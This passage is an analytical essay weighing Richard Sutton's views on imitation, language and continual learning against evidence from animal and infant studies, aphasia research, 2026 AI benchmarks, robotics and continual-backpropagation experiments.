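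In *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, Zentall warns that animals can also end up doing the same thing for simpler reasons than copying each other's movements. A chicken that has eaten its fill often starts eating again when a hungry chicken eats beside it. A duck may ignore a hole in its pen until another duck draws its attention to the hole by escaping through it.

Studies give mixed results on whether squirrels learn to open nuts by watching others. *Grey squirrels (Sciurus carolinensis) show a feature-negative effect specific to social learning* (Hopewell, Leaver and colleagues, 2009) cites a 1980 experiment by Weigl and Hanson in which young red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts more efficiently if they had first seen an adult do it. But when Tamura gave walnuts to squirrels that had grown up without them, only 14 percent acquired the best technique in 50 days,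 and having a demonstrator made no significant difference.

In an experiment by Hopewell and colleagues, grey squirrels watched another squirrel take a nut from one of two pots, then chose a pot themselves. The next nut was always in the same pot for three of the observers and always in the other pot for the remaining three. Over 100 trials each, the squirrels that had to choose the other pot got 59, 62 and 63 right, while those that had to copy got 47, 48 and 49, which is no better than guessing. The difference disappeared when a coloured card, rather than a squirrel, marked the pot. Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time, so a squirrel that sees another dig one up has good reason to look elsewhere.

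The study is small, with only six observers, but it fits Sutton's account well. The squirrels treated another animal's behaviour as evidence about the world, not as an example to follow, which shows that learning by watching can be useful without copying.

Other animals do seem to copy how something is done. *Social Learning in Horses* describes an experiment in which marmosets, a kind of small monkey, watched another marmoset open a container. Those that saw it use its hands all used their hands, and those that saw it use its mouth mostly used their mouths. Dogs that watched a trained dog open a food container with its paw also used a paw, while untrained dogs were more likely to use their mouths. Drawing attention to the container would not by itself explain the choice between paw and mouth. These results count against Sutton's claim, though copying which body part to use is much less than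 copying a skilled movement. Zentall noted that a number of bird species but few mammals appear to imitate.

Copying a face is hard for a human infant because the infant can see the adult's tongue but not its own. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* calls this the correspondence problem, which is how to turn what one sees or hears into a matching sequence of movements. Sutton makes the same point about pronouncing "Paris". Newborns would need some inborn mechanism for imitation to solve the correspondence problem.

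In 1977 Meltzoff and Moore reported that young infants could imitate facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which an adult showed infants aged 12 to 17 days a neutral face for 90 seconds and then one of three gestures: sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth or pushing out the lips. Judges who did not know which gesture each infant had seen watched videos of its responses and ranked the gestures from most to least likely.

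Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested the claim with many more comparisons. They showed 106 infants 11 displays at one, three, six and nine weeks. Nine displays were human gestures or sounds, and the other two were objects, such as a spoon poking through a tube. If infants imitate, they should stick out their tongues more often after seeing someone else do it than after any other display. They did so more often than after seven of the other displays, but not more often than after an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. When the researchers used only the open mouth for comparison, as earlier studies often had, an effect appeared at one and nine weeks, but it disappeared when they used the happy face instead. Infants did not produce any of the nine gestures or sounds more often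 after the matching display than after every other display at any age.

Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 study's data and found imitation of the tongue gesture, but *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) called that analysis statistically liberal. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* objected that most studies with negative results had tested infants after their first week. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, a team that includes several of the 2016 researchers, then combined 336 results from 33 samples in *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* They found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. I find the 2016 study more convincing than this combined result, because pooling many studies that used too few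 comparison gestures would repeat the error in those studies.

When Patel said that children learn by imitating, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" Evidence from Oostenbroek and colleagues supports his choice of age, since they think imitation may first emerge at around six to eight months. Sutton could even be right that imitation is not a basic process, if infants acquire it through other kinds of learning. Zentall reports that some psychologists think young children imitate because adults reward behaviour that happens to match. But even if children build imitation from simpler processes, it can still matter enormously once they have it.

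Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as following a hidden reward or judging amounts, the children and chimpanzees got about 68 percent right and the orangutans 59 percent. On social problems, such as learning a solution from a demonstration or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about half that.

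The physical tests give Sutton's argument some support, since children who could already talk did no better on them than chimpanzees. But the children did far better on the social tests, which measured many of the skills people need in order to learn from one another. Part of that gap may come from the design, since the demonstrators were human, like the children.

Henrich's seal hunters show why this ability matters. Among other things, they copy a way of processing the meat that won't poison anyone. In Patel's retelling, the culture found a working method over many generations, and each new hunter has to copy it before trying to improve it.

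A rough calculation shows the advantage of copying. Suppose the hunt has ten steps with five options each, and only one of the 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations brings any food. Like the untrained network guessing at proofs, a hunter who relies on trial and error gets no reward to learn from until the first success. A hunter who copies a working method can test every change to a single step in 40 attempts. This exaggerates the contrast, because real hunts give some feedback along the way, although a slow-acting poison gives almost none.

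Even rodents may depend on something like this. In the pine forests of Israel, black rats live on seeds that they can reach only by stripping the cones with a complicated technique. Zohar and Terkel (1991), in *Acquisition of Pine Cone Stripping Behaviour in Black Rats (Rattus rattus)*, found that adult rats unfamiliar with the technique could not learn it by trial and error, or even by living with rats that had mastered it, but pups raised by skilled mothers did learn it. The pups may have learned from cones that their mothers had already started, rather than by copying their mothers' movements, but they would still have needed help from the previous generation.

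Sutton called such copying a small thing on top of older kinds of learning, and added that people were animals before they had language. That fairly describes the order in which the abilities evolved, but it doesn't answer Henrich's point that the older abilities would not have been enough to catch the seal.

The evidence strongly supports Sutton's claim that animals don't get supervised lessons in how to move. His claim that nothing like imitation exists is too strong, even for monkeys and dogs. If by calling cultural learning "small" he means that it has little effect on what people can do, he is wrong.

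### Is language a veneer?

People who lose their language can keep much of their ability to think, which is evidence that thinking isn't mostly talking to oneself. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review this evidence in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and work out what another person believes.

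Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Researchers first find a person's language network, the areas that respond when the person reads or listens to sentences, and then give the person arithmetic or logic problems. The network hardly responds to these problems, for which the brain relies on other regions. Conversely, some people speak fluently but have serious difficulties with reasoning. Fedorenko and her co-authors conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that people don't need it for complex thought.

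Evidence that a person can lose language and keep reasoning supports Sutton better than anything he cited himself. It implies that language is in one sense a layer on top of other abilities, which might be largely those we share with other animals.

The best reply is that adults with aphasia had decades of conversation and schooling before the stroke. Their cases show that people can reason without language once they know how, but not that they could have learned to reason as well without it. Two of the same researchers contributed evidence for this reply. *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports tests of people who speak Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a group of objects in front of them, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. They seem to have had the same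 basic sense of quantity as anyone else, but lacked a tool that other cultures had invented and passed on in words.

A patient who still does arithmetic after losing language is using another such tool. The patient may do the sums with other parts of the brain, but almost certainly learned the method from people who explained it. Fedorenko and her co-authors acknowledge that language has transformed human culture and is a powerful tool for transmitting cultural knowledge.

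The brain studies therefore support the view that language is separate from much of thought, but they don't show that it is unimportant. Demonstration alone can pass on some of what a seal hunter knows. It is much harder to demonstrate what to do in a winter that comes once in 50 years, or why a proof works, and a person who had to rediscover such things would mostly fail. Sutton is probably right that language is a late addition to a mind that already worked, but "veneer" is a poor word for it, because people could not have accumulated most of what they now know without language.

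## What machines have shown so far

Sutton's claim about engineering is the easiest of the three to test, because developers have built many systems that start from language. If he is right, those systems should struggle to learn how an unfamiliar world works, to discover anything new, and to keep learning once people are using them.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how AI handles new problems, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no rules or goal given. A player has to try actions to see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. About 500 members of the public played first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation used their median number of actions as a human baseline, so the test measures how much experience a player needs as well as whether it wins.

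At launch, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 percent on the same two setups (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard setup.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had noticed in July how much these changes matter, as its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Some of the early failures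 were therefore due more to limited memory than to poor exploration.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its notes recorded in shorthand where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a separate program for each part of a maze game with guards, first for finding a path, then for combat, then for moving patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

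That script is relevant to Sutton's claim that an LLM's forecast is a real prediction only if a surprise would change the model. In the maze game, Astra could find out that it was wrong and correct its notes and programs. Its weights stayed the same, but what it did is hard to describe as anything but learning from the consequences of its actions.

However, the games are far simpler than a squirrel's world. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. Gary Marcus found the symbolic world models impressive and a vindication of his own approach, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called their robustness the key open question. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, which makes it hard to rule out that OpenAI trained it on similar games. Working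 out a goal is also easier in a game than in an office. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

Animal-AI tests abilities closer to a squirrel's, but its scores are old. It is a simulated arena in which researchers give AI systems tasks from animal psychology, such as finding food behind an obstacle. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues found that language models could do some of these tasks but did worse than children. Those models were several generations behind the ones that now beat most people at ARC-AGI-3.

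### Robots and laundry

Sutton's strongest examples involve bodies, and language models have now controlled simulated ones. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

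GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. This fits Moravec's observation that arithmetic is easier for machines than handling everyday objects.

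Hunt's squirrels also got five practice episodes on the unfamiliar steel beam, and they improved markedly. But they already had years of practice at jumping, and the test lets a model keep only what it can write down. A note can record that a towel slipped, but probably not exactly how a good grip feels. Sutton's point about pronouncing "Paris" applies here, because even with a correct description, the robot still has to find the right movement.

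How a model connects to its robot also makes a large difference. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported in July 2026 that models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *HomeBody*, giving GPT Astra a memory of where things are and a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With these, it tidied a real kitchen it had never seen or been trained on. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found general-purpose agents sufficient for handling objects when the main difficulty is planning.

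So a robot builder can train the language part and the squirrel's part separately and combine them at the end, rather than creating a squirrel first and adding language later. But the robots still need the squirrel's part, and text doesn't supply it. Engineers typically train controllers of this kind by RL in simulation, often with recordings of human movement as targets. The recording shows what the motion should look like, and the controller learns by trial and error which motor commands produce it. Sutton and Javed think people learn from demonstrations in this way, although Sutton would object to the simulator.

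### Learning a model and planning with it

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that AI has "no instances" of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. He acknowledged that someone might produce a counterexample, and at least two are well known.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It turns its observations into an internal state. One learned function predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action, and another estimates how good each state is. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible futures before it moves. DreamerV3, introduced by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2023, learns a model from its own experience and trains its policy on sequences it generates with that model. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps,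 without human examples. Both programs look much like the agent with four learned parts that Sutton wants, so his remark is wrong as he put it.

Javed immediately narrowed the claim, adding "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." He said that existing models predict the next second or millisecond, while people plan with larger units, such as taking a flight to another city. His version is much easier to defend, because MuZero and DreamerV3 both predict one short step at a time.

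The size of the unit matters because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. A task of 1,000 steps with four possible actions at each has 4^1,000 possible sequences, a number with 603 digits. If an agent groups the steps into ten stages with four options for each, it has only 4^10, or about a million, to consider. A good value function lets a planner ignore most sequences in either case, but short steps still make distant goals hard to reach.

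GPT-6 Astra may be a counterexample even to the narrower claim. In ARC-AGI-3, it worked out units such as "extend this arm to length 3" for a game it had never played, then planned with them. It arguably did not discover these abstractions from nothing, because the human writing it was trained on already described mazes, guards and patrols. That may not matter to an engineer who wants a machine that forms useful abstractions. If Astra counts, the best example so far of what Sutton and Javed are looking for is a system that started from text.

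### Can they discover anything?

In a speech in mid-2026, Sutton argued that ordinary generative AI cannot make real discoveries. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he used an old joke about research whose good parts weren't novel and whose novel parts weren't good. He said the credit for a model's good output usually belongs to the material it learned from, and that people call output hallucination when it goes beyond that material on a question of fact.

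Sutton thinks discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. Evolution, scientists, and RL agents all do this. A purely generative model produces plenty of variations but cannot evaluate them, so a valuable idea is lost unless a person notices it.

The mathematical results of 2026 appear to refute Sutton's argument. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

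These results show that a system that starts from language can do more than rearrange what people have written. They are consistent with Sutton's argument, because he was criticizing models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. He had said that AlphaProof, a mathematics program, and Claude Code, a programming agent built on an LLM, were capable of true discovery, because a proof can be checked and a program can be tested. The Jacobian counterexample fits this description, since it can be checked by computing a determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

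This defence means that Sutton's criticism no longer applies to most of what the leading labs are trying to build, because they already train their models by RL and let the models test their own work. His list of discoverers also includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and learned mainly by supervised learning from shapes that scientists had already measured. AlphaFold does estimate how reliable each prediction is, which might count as evaluation. But if so, supervised learning can teach a system to evaluate, and his distinction is less sharp than it sounds.

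Sutton's second defence is the distinction he drew for Patel between mathematics and learning about the physical world. The difference is real, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be no evidence that a machine can learn how an unfamiliar chemical behaves. But a proof checker can check only steps that someone has already written out. To find a long proof, the model also has to estimate which unfinished ideas are worth pursuing, and the rules of logic don't provide that estimate. In Sutton's terms, it needs a good value function, and these models acquired theirs from human text followed by RL.

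The organisers of the ARC Prize see a closer connection between mathematics and exploration than Sutton does. According to Faisal, they think the recent proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, including planning, memory and exploration. This is an interpretation, and nobody has yet tested it in a laboratory science, where experiments are slow and results are noisy. The organisers' next test, due in early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

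### Why learning would have to continue

Sutton's remaining objection is that LLMs stop learning when their developers release them. He thinks this is fatal because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it. They argue that this is nearly obvious, because the world contains other agents, and two equally large minds can't contain complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to approximate, and Sutton concludes that it should keep adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is in.

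Continual learning makes a small mind more accurate than any fixed setting could. Suppose a bird feeder is full on 90 percent of summer days and 10 percent of winter days. A squirrel that can store only one fixed estimate does best with 50 percent, which is wrong by 40 points all year. If it instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each day's result, then three weeks after the season changes the estimate has moved, on average, almost 90 percent of the way to the new rate.

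But a squirrel that can store two numbers could keep 90 for summer and 10 for winter, and switch between them without changing either. LLMs do something like this when they learn in context. The text a model is given indicates the situation, and the model responds differently while its weights stay fixed. Javed accepts that context changes a model's state, but he thinks this isn't enough because there will always be more situations than anyone prepared the model for.

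Javed's best example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains have replaced something that had been true for 20 years, and Javed thinks this requires the equivalent of changing weights.

GPT-6 Astra learned games in ARC-AGI-3 that nobody had described to it, which shows that learning in context goes further than this argument suggests. Better record-keeping may extend it again. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize for best paper by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. But a game lasts only hours. Over the years of an accountant's job, a model that had to look up everything it had learned about its clients would be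 in a worse position than a colleague who knew it.

### Forgetting

Developers could update a language model's weights after every conversation, but learning new things this way would damage what the model had learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes.

A squirrel might judge feeders by adding up weights for their features. Say "wooden" has a weight of 0.5, "tall" 0.5 and "short" 0, so the squirrel correctly gives a tall wooden feeder a value of 1. Then it meets a short wooden feeder, expects 0.5, and finds it empty. If it corrects the error by lowering both weights equally, "wooden" drops to 0.25 and "short" to −0.25. The squirrel now correctly values the short feeder at 0, but it values the tall one at only 0.75, although the tall feeder hasn't changed.

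Sutton told the Sequoia Capital hosts that forgetting is "totally curable". His cure starts by giving every weight its own learning rate, or step size. If "wooden" takes a tenth of the correction and "short" takes the rest, the weights become 0.45 and −0.45. The short feeder is still valued at 0, but the tall one keeps a value of 0.95. The network has to learn the step sizes too. A method Sutton published in 1992 raises a weight's step size when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out.

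The second part is continual backpropagation, which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. A new network starts with random weights, which give its units, the small elements that respond to features of the input, a variety of starting points. Training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation restores it as follows:

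1. It updates all the weights in the ordinary way.
2. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are.
3. Every so often, it picks the least useful unit among those old enough to have had a fair chance.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network currently does.

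In a layer of 500 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update, the method replaces only about one unit every 200 updates. This process is a small version of what Sutton means by discovery. Random weights provide variation, and ordinary training then shows which new units are worth keeping.

To test continual backpropagation, the researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two new kinds, and so on through thousands of tasks. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. With continual backpropagation, the network kept learning new tasks well.

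These results are good evidence that standard networks lose their ability to learn, and that a simple change can preserve it. They don't show that Sutton can cure forgetting, because the picture test scored the network only on its current task, and a network could do well on that while forgetting all the earlier ones. The networks were also tiny compared with an LLM, and it is not yet known whether separate step sizes would solve forgetting at that scale.

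Some companies already update models in use, by a cruder method. Huang pointed out that Cursor, which makes a code editor, changes the weights of the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Javed agreed that this is continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch, which protects old knowledge because no single example dominates. He complained that he can't teach his own copy anything without competing with "100,000 other people". Still, Cursor's system shows that a model that starts from language doesn't need to have frozen weights.

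### Twenty watts

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build that kind of machine. Constantin reported that when they left their previous company, Keen Technologies, in July 2026, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The lab's most ambitious goal is an agent with a trillion parameters, or weights, that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

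Sutton has a point about efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of its games. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is for the whole test and covers much more than electricity, but the gap is so large that it would remain even after a large correction.

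The 20-watt goal is still a forecast. Javed conceded that it is impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton said five to ten years of normal progress in computing would bring a hundredfold improvement, so a 2,000-watt version should be possible today. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, as he assumed, it improves about 100 times in ten years but only about 10 times in five. The lab was in its earliest stages when Cole wrote about it, and Sutton told the Sequoia hosts he hoped to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.
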